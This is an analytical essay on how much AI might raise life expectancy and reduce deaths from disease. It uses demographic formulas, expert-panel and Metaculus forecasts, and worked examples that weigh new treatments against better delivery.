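Preventing a newborn's death in the United States adds about 79 years of life, while preventing a death at 65 adds about 20. The risk of death also climbs steeply with age. In rich countries the adult death rate rises by roughly 9 percent with each year of age, so it doubles about every eight years. If death rates halved at every age, a 68-year-old would face about the same risk as a 60-year-old does now. Everyone would in effect be about eight years younger, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years:

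years gained = ln(old death rate ÷ new death rate) ÷ 0.09

For a halving, this is 0.693 ÷ 0.09, or 7.7 years. The same formula gives the fall in death rates needed for a life expectancy of 95 or 150, which both appear in forecasts about AI. American death rates for 2024 rise slightly more slowly with age, by about 8 percent a year between the late forties and about 80, so the table gives results for both 8 and 9 percent.

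| | Rates rise 9% per year of age | Rates rise 8% per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from halving death rates | 7.7 years | 8.7 years |
| Fall needed to go from 79 to 95 | 76% | 72% |
| Fall needed to go from 79 to 150 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

For life expectancy to reach 150, death rates at every age would have to fall to about one six-hundredth of their present level. A 100-year-old's risk of dying would then be about the same as a 29-year-old's today, or lower.

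The formula assumes that death rates rise at the same pace throughout adult life and that they fall by the same percentage at every age and for every cause, including accidents. It ignores childhood deaths, which have little effect on life expectancy in rich countries. It works reasonably well for small changes. Bor and colleagues found American death rates 38 percent above those of other rich countries. By the formula, that should lower life expectancy by 3.6 years, and Western Europe's life expectancy is 3.5 years higher than America's. The result for 150 is much less certain because nobody has verifiably lived past 122.

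The assumption that death rates fall at every age matters most. Sauerberg (2026), in *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*, calculated how German life expectancy would change if death rates between ages 50 and 80 fell by 5 percent a year while rates at other ages stayed the same. It would rise by 0.28 years in the first year but by only 0.08 in the thirtieth. After 30 years, death rates between ages 50 and 80 would be 79 percent lower, but life expectancy would have risen only from 81.1 to 86.2 years.

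The formula implies that a 79 percent fall in death rates at every age would add about 17 years to life expectancy instead of five. The gain is smaller in Sauerberg's example because almost everyone reaches 80 and then dies at the same rates as before. AI could make great progress against diseases of middle age and still add only a few years to life expectancy, unless it also kept more people alive in their eighties and nineties.

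### What curing cancer would add

In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues estimated that eliminating cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy. Cancer causes a fifth of deaths, but the average gain is small because a cure would extend only the lives of people who would otherwise have died of it. If one person in five gains 15 years, the average gain is three.

Those people would not gain more because most are already old when cancer kills them. A cured 72-year-old still has a 72-year-old's heart and brain, and will usually die of something else within 10 or 20 years. The formula gives a similar answer of 2.5 years for removing a fifth of deaths at every age. The true figure is a little higher because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age than in extreme old age.

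A three-year gain in life expectancy is still a large benefit. It is more than half the gap between the United States and Japan, and the people saved would have many extra years with their families. Life expectancy is a poor measure of that benefit because it averages the gain over everyone and leaves out the relief from illness and fear that a cure would bring.

Curing several diseases at once would add more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each one alone. People saved from cancer or heart disease often die of the other soon afterward. If both were cured, neither could cut short the years gained from curing the other. Clean water and sewers were more effective together than separately because of the same kind of interaction.

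### Whether life expectancy is nearing a limit

In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in each year's leading country had risen in nearly a straight line, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. The gain was about three months per year. They also listed experts who had wrongly predicted a ceiling. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years, although women in New Zealand had already passed it. In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues argued that 50-year-olds were unlikely to live more than another 35 years on average without a breakthrough against aging, but Japanese women passed that mark within a few years.

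These failures are a good reason to distrust any precise ceiling on life expectancy. But they don't show that the upward trend will continue, because much of the earlier rise came from preventing child deaths, and a country where few children die has little more to gain that way.

Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with data from 1990 to 2019 for the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with long-lived populations. Gains in life expectancy had slowed in most of these places. They concluded that, unless medicine can slow aging itself, no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100.

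José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by forecasting how long real generations in 23 rich countries will live. For people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each successive birth year. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is only about two and a half to three and a half months. None of these generations is on course to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from mortality below age five, where there are few deaths left to prevent. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that old people are close to a biological limit.

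Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, dispute that progress in the leading countries has slowed. They modeled the yearly gains in the female record since 1836, allowing both the average gain and its variability to change at unknown dates. They estimated only a 7 percent probability that the average had ever changed, but found strong evidence that the gains had become steadier. They argue that a run of steady, ordinary years can look like a slowdown when compared with a line fitted to the whole record.

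There are two reasons to doubt that this settles the question. First, the probability of a change fell to about 1 percent when only the last ten years of data were used, but ten years is too short a period to reveal a modest slowdown. Second, the model puts the average gain at only 0.18 years per year, although the record rose by roughly 42 years between 1840 and 2023, or 0.23 years per year. This is probably because the model gives more weight to recent decades than to the more volatile nineteenth century. If so, the supposedly constant pace mostly reflects the slower gains of recent decades.

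Dowd and colleagues found that the decline in mortality slowed in most rich countries in the decade before 2020, but continued steadily in Japan, South Korea and Denmark. Dowd takes this as a sign that a biological ceiling did not cause the slowdown. Her argument is strongest for countries like the United States and Britain, which are well below the record life expectancy and where progress against heart disease has stalled. It is a weaker guide to what will happen in the countries with the highest life expectancy.

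Mortality forecasting methods have a poor record, with errors in both directions. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) tested several on past data, forecasting up to 50 years ahead. Two standard methods put life expectancy more than three years too low on average, while the paper's version of the United Nations method put it more than three years too high.

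The choice between these views matters fairly little for AI forecasts. Record female life expectancy would rise by about two years in a decade at 0.18 years per year, and by two and a half at 0.25. It would pass 100 in the 2090s at the slower pace and in the 2070s at the faster one. Neither trend comes close to 150 this century, so a forecast that high depends on a much faster rise than in the past.

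### Treatments that slow aging

The most plausible source of such a break is a treatment that slows aging itself. Blagosklonny (2021), a leading advocate of this approach, argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that doctors now mostly keep people alive with one disease after another, whereas a drug that slowed aging would delay all of them together. Restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin have done this in animals, but nobody has shown that any drug does it in people.

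Slowing aging would make death rates rise more gradually with age. This would extend life much more than lowering the rates by a fixed percentage. In a population where 30-year-olds can expect to live to about 80 and death rates rise 9 percent with each year of age, halving that pace from age 30 onward would let them live to about 116 on average. Raising the average to 150 would require cutting the pace by about two-thirds, to just under 3 percent a year. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is easier to imagine than separately preventing 99.8 percent of deaths from every cause.

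The same treatment would add only about six years if it began at 70, because a 70-year-old already has a high risk of dying, and slower aging would not reduce that risk. To help people who are already old as much as those who start younger, a treatment would have to reverse some of the damage.

History offers little guidance on whether such treatments are possible. In earlier work, Patricio found no lasting change in the rate at which individuals age across 12 populations, after accounting for shocks such as wars and epidemics. If that is right, better food, clean water, vaccines and heart drugs lengthened lives by delaying or preventing deaths, while people went on aging at the same rate. The finding doesn't show that the rate is fixed, since none of those measures aimed to change it.

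In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that even modest life extension could lead to far larger advances, because people who gained a few decades might live to benefit from better treatments. For this to continue indefinitely, death rates would have to fall as fast as a person's risk of death rises with age. By the formula, they would have to fall by almost 9 percent every year at every age, whereas the long-run rise in record female life expectancy corresponds to a fall of about 2 percent a year.

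## What forecasts of AI's health benefits assume

Forecasts of AI's effect on health usually give one number for deaths or life expectancy, without dividing the gain between new treatments and better delivery. Readers can't tell from that number alone what would have to happen for the forecast to come true. They can often work out the underlying assumptions, which differ more between forecasts than the headline numbers do.

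### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives their answers from June and July 2026 on what AI might do for health and incomes. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. About 40 percent worked in computer science, 35 percent in policy, 15 percent in the AI industry and 10 percent in economics. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions. None of the expert groups specializes in health, so the forecasts about tuberculosis and aging are mostly the opinions of AI experts.

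The panelists made separate forecasts for different levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that reviews literature and cleans data but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way. Nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best human minds and finishes in days, weeks or months research that used to take years.

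| | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 79 (2023) | 85 | 95 |

Each forecast is the median, so half of the experts gave a higher number and half a lower one. Superforecasters and the public showed the same pattern for the three infections, but their forecasts differed less between slow and rapid progress.

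The definition of rapid progress largely assumes that medical discoveries will happen, because it includes "bespoke cancer cures" among the things AI researchers can create. It leaves open whether those discoveries will reach patients. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep people from using it.

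The panelists had to fill that gap themselves, as their written reasons show. Many doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce deaths from the three infections in the near term, because they thought poverty and inadequate health systems kept those deaths high. Several thought AI could save lives by reducing poverty. Many expected life expectancy to rise more for richer Americans, while optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could use. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could gain a lot by catching up.

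The forecast for slow AI progress is a life expectancy of 85 in 2100, less than a year above Japan's today. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and another 13 years by 2100 would take it to 92. The slow forecast is seven years below that trend, while the rapid one is only three years above it. Most of the ten-year gap between the forecasts therefore comes from the experts' pessimism about a world with slow AI progress. They may be right to be pessimistic, since so few American children now die that saving more of them can add little to life expectancy.

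The slow scenario also includes AI, but it describes AI only as of 2030, and AI could change a lot by 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that if AI comes to outperform most professionals at non-physical work this century, it will do so by 2050. The difference of 1.15 million deaths is therefore closer to the value of getting capable AI early than to the value of having it at all.

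Part of the slow scenario may already be out of date. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, a few months after the panel made its health forecasts, Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. The assumption that AI "rarely" solves hard problems no longer holds in mathematics, though it may still hold in medicine.

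Medians also leave out unlikely disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. A tenth of today's population is over 800 million people, so the four extra percentage points mean more than 30 million expected deaths. If the gap in annual deaths from the three infections widened steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million in 2050, rapid progress would prevent about 12 million deaths. This comparison is crude because it multiplies medians from separate surveys and leaves out benefits from treating other diseases, but a forecast of lives saved by rapid AI is incomplete if it ignores the panel's view of the risk.

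### Two forecasts that leave AI out

*Frontiers in Disease Prevention* (2026) contains separate forecasts of factors that the panel combined. Coefficient Giving commissioned it from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, which asked 15 of its most accurate forecasters about particular products. For M72, a tuberculosis vaccine, they forecast how well it would work, when regulators would license it and how many people would get it.

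An earlier trial found that the vaccine M72 prevented about 50 percent of cases of tuberculosis of the lungs. The forecasters expected about 45 percent in the current trial of 20,000 people, because promising early results tend to shrink in larger trials. Their median date for a license was February 2032, and they gave a 28 percent chance that no license would come before 2040. They expected 168 million people to have completed vaccination by 2040, but gave a 34 percent chance that fewer than 200,000 would.

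Some of those bad outcomes would result from the trial failing, and others could result from a shortage of the vaccine. M72 needs an ingredient that its developer, GSK, also uses in a shingles vaccine with sales of about $4 billion a year. Making enough of the ingredient for a tuberculosis vaccine would require investing about $200 million, which GSK has declined to do for a product that would earn far less than the shingles vaccine. Another company would need a license and perhaps two extra years to learn to make the ingredient. Even with enough vaccine, delivery would be hard because M72 takes two doses and adults don't have the regular clinic visits that infants do. Only about 20 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa complete the two-dose schedule for the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer.

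The forecasters saw a different obstacle for gene-drive mosquitoes, which Amodei hopes could wipe out malaria. They regarded the science as essentially ready but did not expect a first release until 2036. Officials who approve a release risk their careers if it goes wrong and get little reward if it succeeds. Better AI could improve the mosquitoes without changing that incentive. The forecasters did not mention AI in the leading factors they listed for any of the products. That may be an oversight for events ten years away, but AI could do little about most of the delays they described.

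The Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to estimate what people die of and suffer from, takes a broader approach. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, 2024) projects deaths and illness from trends in income, schooling, birth rates, vaccination and 68 risk factors, such as smoking and unsafe water. In its main forecast, life expectancy keeps rising everywhere, but more slowly than in the three decades before Covid-19.

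IHME's *GBD 2021 Forecasting* (2024) models what would happen if the world gradually eliminated certain risks by 2050. One scenario removes unsafe water and smoke from household fuels, and cuts outdoor air pollution and warming. Another removes smoking, poor diet, obesity, high blood pressure and similar risks. A third ends child malnutrition and raises coverage of common vaccines to 100 percent. Together, the three would reduce the healthy years lost to illness and early death in 2050 by 15.4 percent compared with the main forecast. The second scenario alone would reduce them by 13 percent.

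In the scenario with better nutrition and full vaccination, the loss falls by only 2 percent even in sub-Saharan Africa, where the effect is largest, and the margin of error includes zero. This small effect does not mean that vaccines matter little, because the main forecast already expects child deaths to fall a long way and the scenario counts only the improvement beyond that. Children who survive also grow up and eventually get other diseases, which adds to the loss in 2050.

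These scenarios do not specify how to eliminate the risks. The model would give the same result whether high blood pressure disappeared because everyone took existing pills or because of a new injection that lasted for life. The main forecast extends past trends in death rates, which include the effects of past discoveries. It therefore assumes that medicine will keep improving at roughly the same pace, without specifying any new treatments.

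| Forecast | Discovery | Reach | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI | Far faster by 2030, by definition | Each panelist decides | Each panelist decides |
| Metaculus | Named products, which may fail | A separate forecast of people vaccinated | Enters only through funding and prices |
| GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, main forecast | Past trends continue | Vaccination and risks follow trends | Projected for each country |
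| GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, better scenarios | Past trends continue | Risks disappear and vaccines reach everyone by 2050 | Same as the main forecast |

The Metaculus method is the easiest to check because each part can be judged right or wrong separately. However, it covers only a few products and can't include treatments that nobody has thought of yet, which are the kind Amodei expects AI to produce.

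### Whether AI could save lives by raising incomes

Some panelists thought AI would reduce deaths mainly by making poor countries richer. We can test this idea against the panel's own forecasts of economic growth. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, more than double their recent rate of about 2 percent. Emerging and developing economies would grow by close to 6 percent, up from 4.4 percent in 2025 but about the same as their annual growth in the 2000s.

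Panelists gave two reasons for the modest gain. Poor countries have usually grown by moving workers from farms into factories and offices, and AI might do those jobs instead. Robots might also let rich countries bring manufacturing home.

If rapid AI raised growth in poorer countries from 4.4 to 6 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, their incomes would end up about 36 percent higher than otherwise. Pritchett and Summers estimate that 10 percent more income lowers infant mortality by 2 to 4 percent, so infant mortality would be about 6 to 11 percent lower. If deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria responded in the same way, they would fall from 1.65 million to roughly 1.5 million, while the panel's forecast for rapid AI is 500,000.

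Even at the upper end of the estimate, income alone would produce that difference only if poorer countries were about 20 times as rich in 2050 as they would be with slow AI. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that these countries' economies would grow by 11 percent or more in 2050. Twenty years of growth at 11 percent would reduce deaths by 22 to 39 percent, well short of the 70 percent difference between the two forecasts.

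Infant mortality is an imperfect guide because most people who die of tuberculosis or HIV are adults. Tuberculosis may depend more on poverty than infant mortality does, since extra food roughly halved it among patients' families in the Indian trial. But a somewhat stronger effect of income would not make up the shortfall, so most of the panel's gain must come from better treatments or from better delivery at a given income.

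That is hard to reconcile with the panelists' written doubts about new treatments. They may expect new treatments to matter in the longer term, or expect AI to help run health systems. Some may have assumed that much better AI would mean far fewer deaths, without working out how.

Rich countries could also pay for more of the delivery. If their economies grew by 5 percent a year for 20 years, they would end up almost 80 percent larger than if they had grown by 2 percent. Their aid budgets would be larger by the same proportion if they gave away the same share of income. But in 2025 donors cut health aid by about a fifth while their economies were growing, so an increase in aid depends on politics as much as on AI.

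### A forecast with its assumptions stated

A simple formula makes the assumptions about discovery and reach explicit:

deaths = untreated deaths × (1 − efficacy × reach)

Untreated deaths are those that would occur if nobody got the treatment. Efficacy is the share of deaths that the treatment prevents among people who get it. Suppose a disease would kill 1 million people a year untreated, and a treatment with 60 percent efficacy reaches half of them. It prevents 300,000 deaths a year, or 30 percent, which leaves 700,000.

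| | Efficacy | Reach | Deaths per year | Lives saved compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 50% | 700,000 | – |
| Better treatment | 90% | 50% | 550,000 | 150,000 |
| Better delivery | 60% | 90% | 460,000 | 240,000 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 190,000 | 510,000 |

The separate effects of the two improvements add up to 390,000 lives saved, but making both together saves 510,000. The extra 120,000 are people who need both, because existing delivery wouldn't reach them and the old treatment wouldn't save them.

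As with food and clean water, the number of lives credited to each improvement depends on which comes first. The better treatment saves 150,000 lives if it comes first and 270,000 if delivery has already improved. A forecaster who expects excellent delivery should therefore expect new drugs to save more lives. Likewise, there is more reason to invest in clinics if we expect AI to discover superb drugs.

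The panel's forecasts differ by 70 percent between slow and rapid AI. In the example, neither a better treatment nor wider delivery could achieve that alone. A perfect treatment that reached half of patients would reduce deaths by only 29 percent, and delivering the existing treatment to everyone would reduce them by 43 percent. Raising both effectiveness and coverage to 90 percent would reduce deaths by 73 percent. The example's starting numbers are invented, and existing HIV drugs are much more than 60 percent effective, so better delivery could achieve more for HIV.

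Wider access to an existing treatment can prevent far more deaths than a better treatment would. Oral rehydration could prevent about 93 percent of deaths from diarrhea but reaches about 37 percent of children in a large group of poorer countries, so it prevents roughly 34 percent of the deaths. A perfect replacement with the same reach would prevent 37 percent. Getting the existing drink to 85 percent of children, the share Sierra Leone has reached with rehydration therapy, would prevent 79 percent. No drug can yet stop Alzheimer's disease, so a better drug would help those patients more than wider use of existing ones.

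M72 looks more like oral rehydration. The WHO projects demand for more than 3 billion courses of tuberculosis vaccine between 2030 and 2040. If roughly that many people could benefit, 168 million vaccinations would reach under 6 percent of them. At 45 percent efficacy, the vaccine would prevent only about 2.5 percent of cases in the whole group. Better science could at most roughly double the efficacy, while reach could grow almost eighteenfold.

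### What difference the arrival date makes

A new treatment can't reduce mortality until patients can get it. Murphy and colleagues gave their panelists an industry estimate that, between 2011 and 2020, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1 trials to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of 2031 would reach patients in the middle of 2041. If the process took half as long, the drug would reach them in 2036.

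The next table shows the lives saved in the same example from 2031 through 2050, compared with changing nothing. The better treatment arrives at the start of the year shown, and everyone who would have received the old one switches immediately.

| Better treatment arrives | Lives saved if reach stays at 50% | Lives saved if reach is 90% from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4.8 million |
| 2046 | 0.75 million | 6.15 million |
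| 2041 | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
| 2036 | 2.25 million | 8.85 million |
| 2031 | 3 million | 10.2 million |

In the table, bringing the treatment forward from 2041 to 2036 saves 750,000 lives when reach is 50 percent and 1.35 million when it is 90 percent. Faster trials therefore save almost twice as many lives where delivery is good. Improving delivery also has an advantage in the short term, because health services can start using an existing treatment more widely now.

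The table favors delivery over discovery in one way, because it assumes that reach jumps to 90 percent immediately. Oral rehydration still falls short of that after more than half a century. If reach instead rose steadily from 50 to 90 percent over the 20 years, better delivery alone would save about 2.4 million lives, half the table's figure. But new treatments also spread slowly. If the treatment that arrived in 2041 replaced the old one steadily over ten years, it would save about 750,000 lives by the end of 2050, also half the table's figure.

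The formula has other weaknesses. It treats efficacy and reach as independent, but patients and donors are more interested in treatments that work well. The Metaculus forecasters rated the M72 trial's result 90 out of 100 for its importance to how many people would get the vaccine. The people hardest to reach are often at the highest risk, so reaching the last tenth may save more lives than reaching the first. Vaccines can also protect people who never receive them by slowing the spread of infection. Anyone who thinks these effects are large can adjust the numbers in the formula, which is harder to do with a single forecast of 500,000 deaths.

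### What to look for by 2030

Actuaries, who estimate how long people will live for insurers and pension funds, face the same problem. One essay in the Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025) argues for basing projections on the separate causes of change, and another recommends watching for early signs. The table lists some early signs that should be visible by 2030.

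| What to watch | Would favor the discovery view | Would favor the delivery view |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials of AI-discovered drugs | Clearly more than 40% succeed | Success stays near 40%, the usual rate |
| Time from first trial to approval | Drugs for slow diseases get through in about five years | Only drugs for fast-moving diseases speed up |
| M72 trial, due to finish around mid-2028 | The vaccine fails, so a better one is still needed | It works, but the supply dispute holds it back |
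| Lenacapavir | Cheap generics carry it well past 3 million people by the end of 2028 | It falls short although the price is $40 a year |
| AI tools in African clinics | Large trials find no improvement in patients' health | More patients start treatment and fewer die |
| AI screening for tuberculosis | Countries that use it find patients no faster than others | They find and treat a larger share of patients |

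AI-discovered drugs had done better than other drugs in phase 1 trials, but by the end of 2023 only about 40 percent of those tested in phase 2 had succeeded, which is similar to the rate for other drugs. The phase 2 figure is based on only a few drugs.

Some popular measures would be weak evidence of AI's health benefits. According to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026), AI-assisted tuberculosis screening was running in more than 22 countries by March 2026. This shows that health services are willing to adopt it. To learn whether it saves lives, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without it, and to count the patients who finish treatment as well as those the screening finds. The number of AI-designed molecules is also weak evidence, since a company can design more of them without helping a patient.

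Each view could also be right about some diseases. AI might produce a good drug for Alzheimer's while the main obstacle to preventing tuberculosis deaths remains finding and treating patients. A single total for "lives saved by AI" would hide this difference, so researchers should record results for each disease.

National life expectancy will still be almost useless in 2030 for testing the panel's two forecasts for 2100. If American life expectancy rose in a straight line toward each forecast, the two paths would be only about half a year apart after four years. By the formula for halving death rates, the fall in American death rates in 2024 alone was equivalent to a gain of about 0.4 years, and it had little to do with AI.
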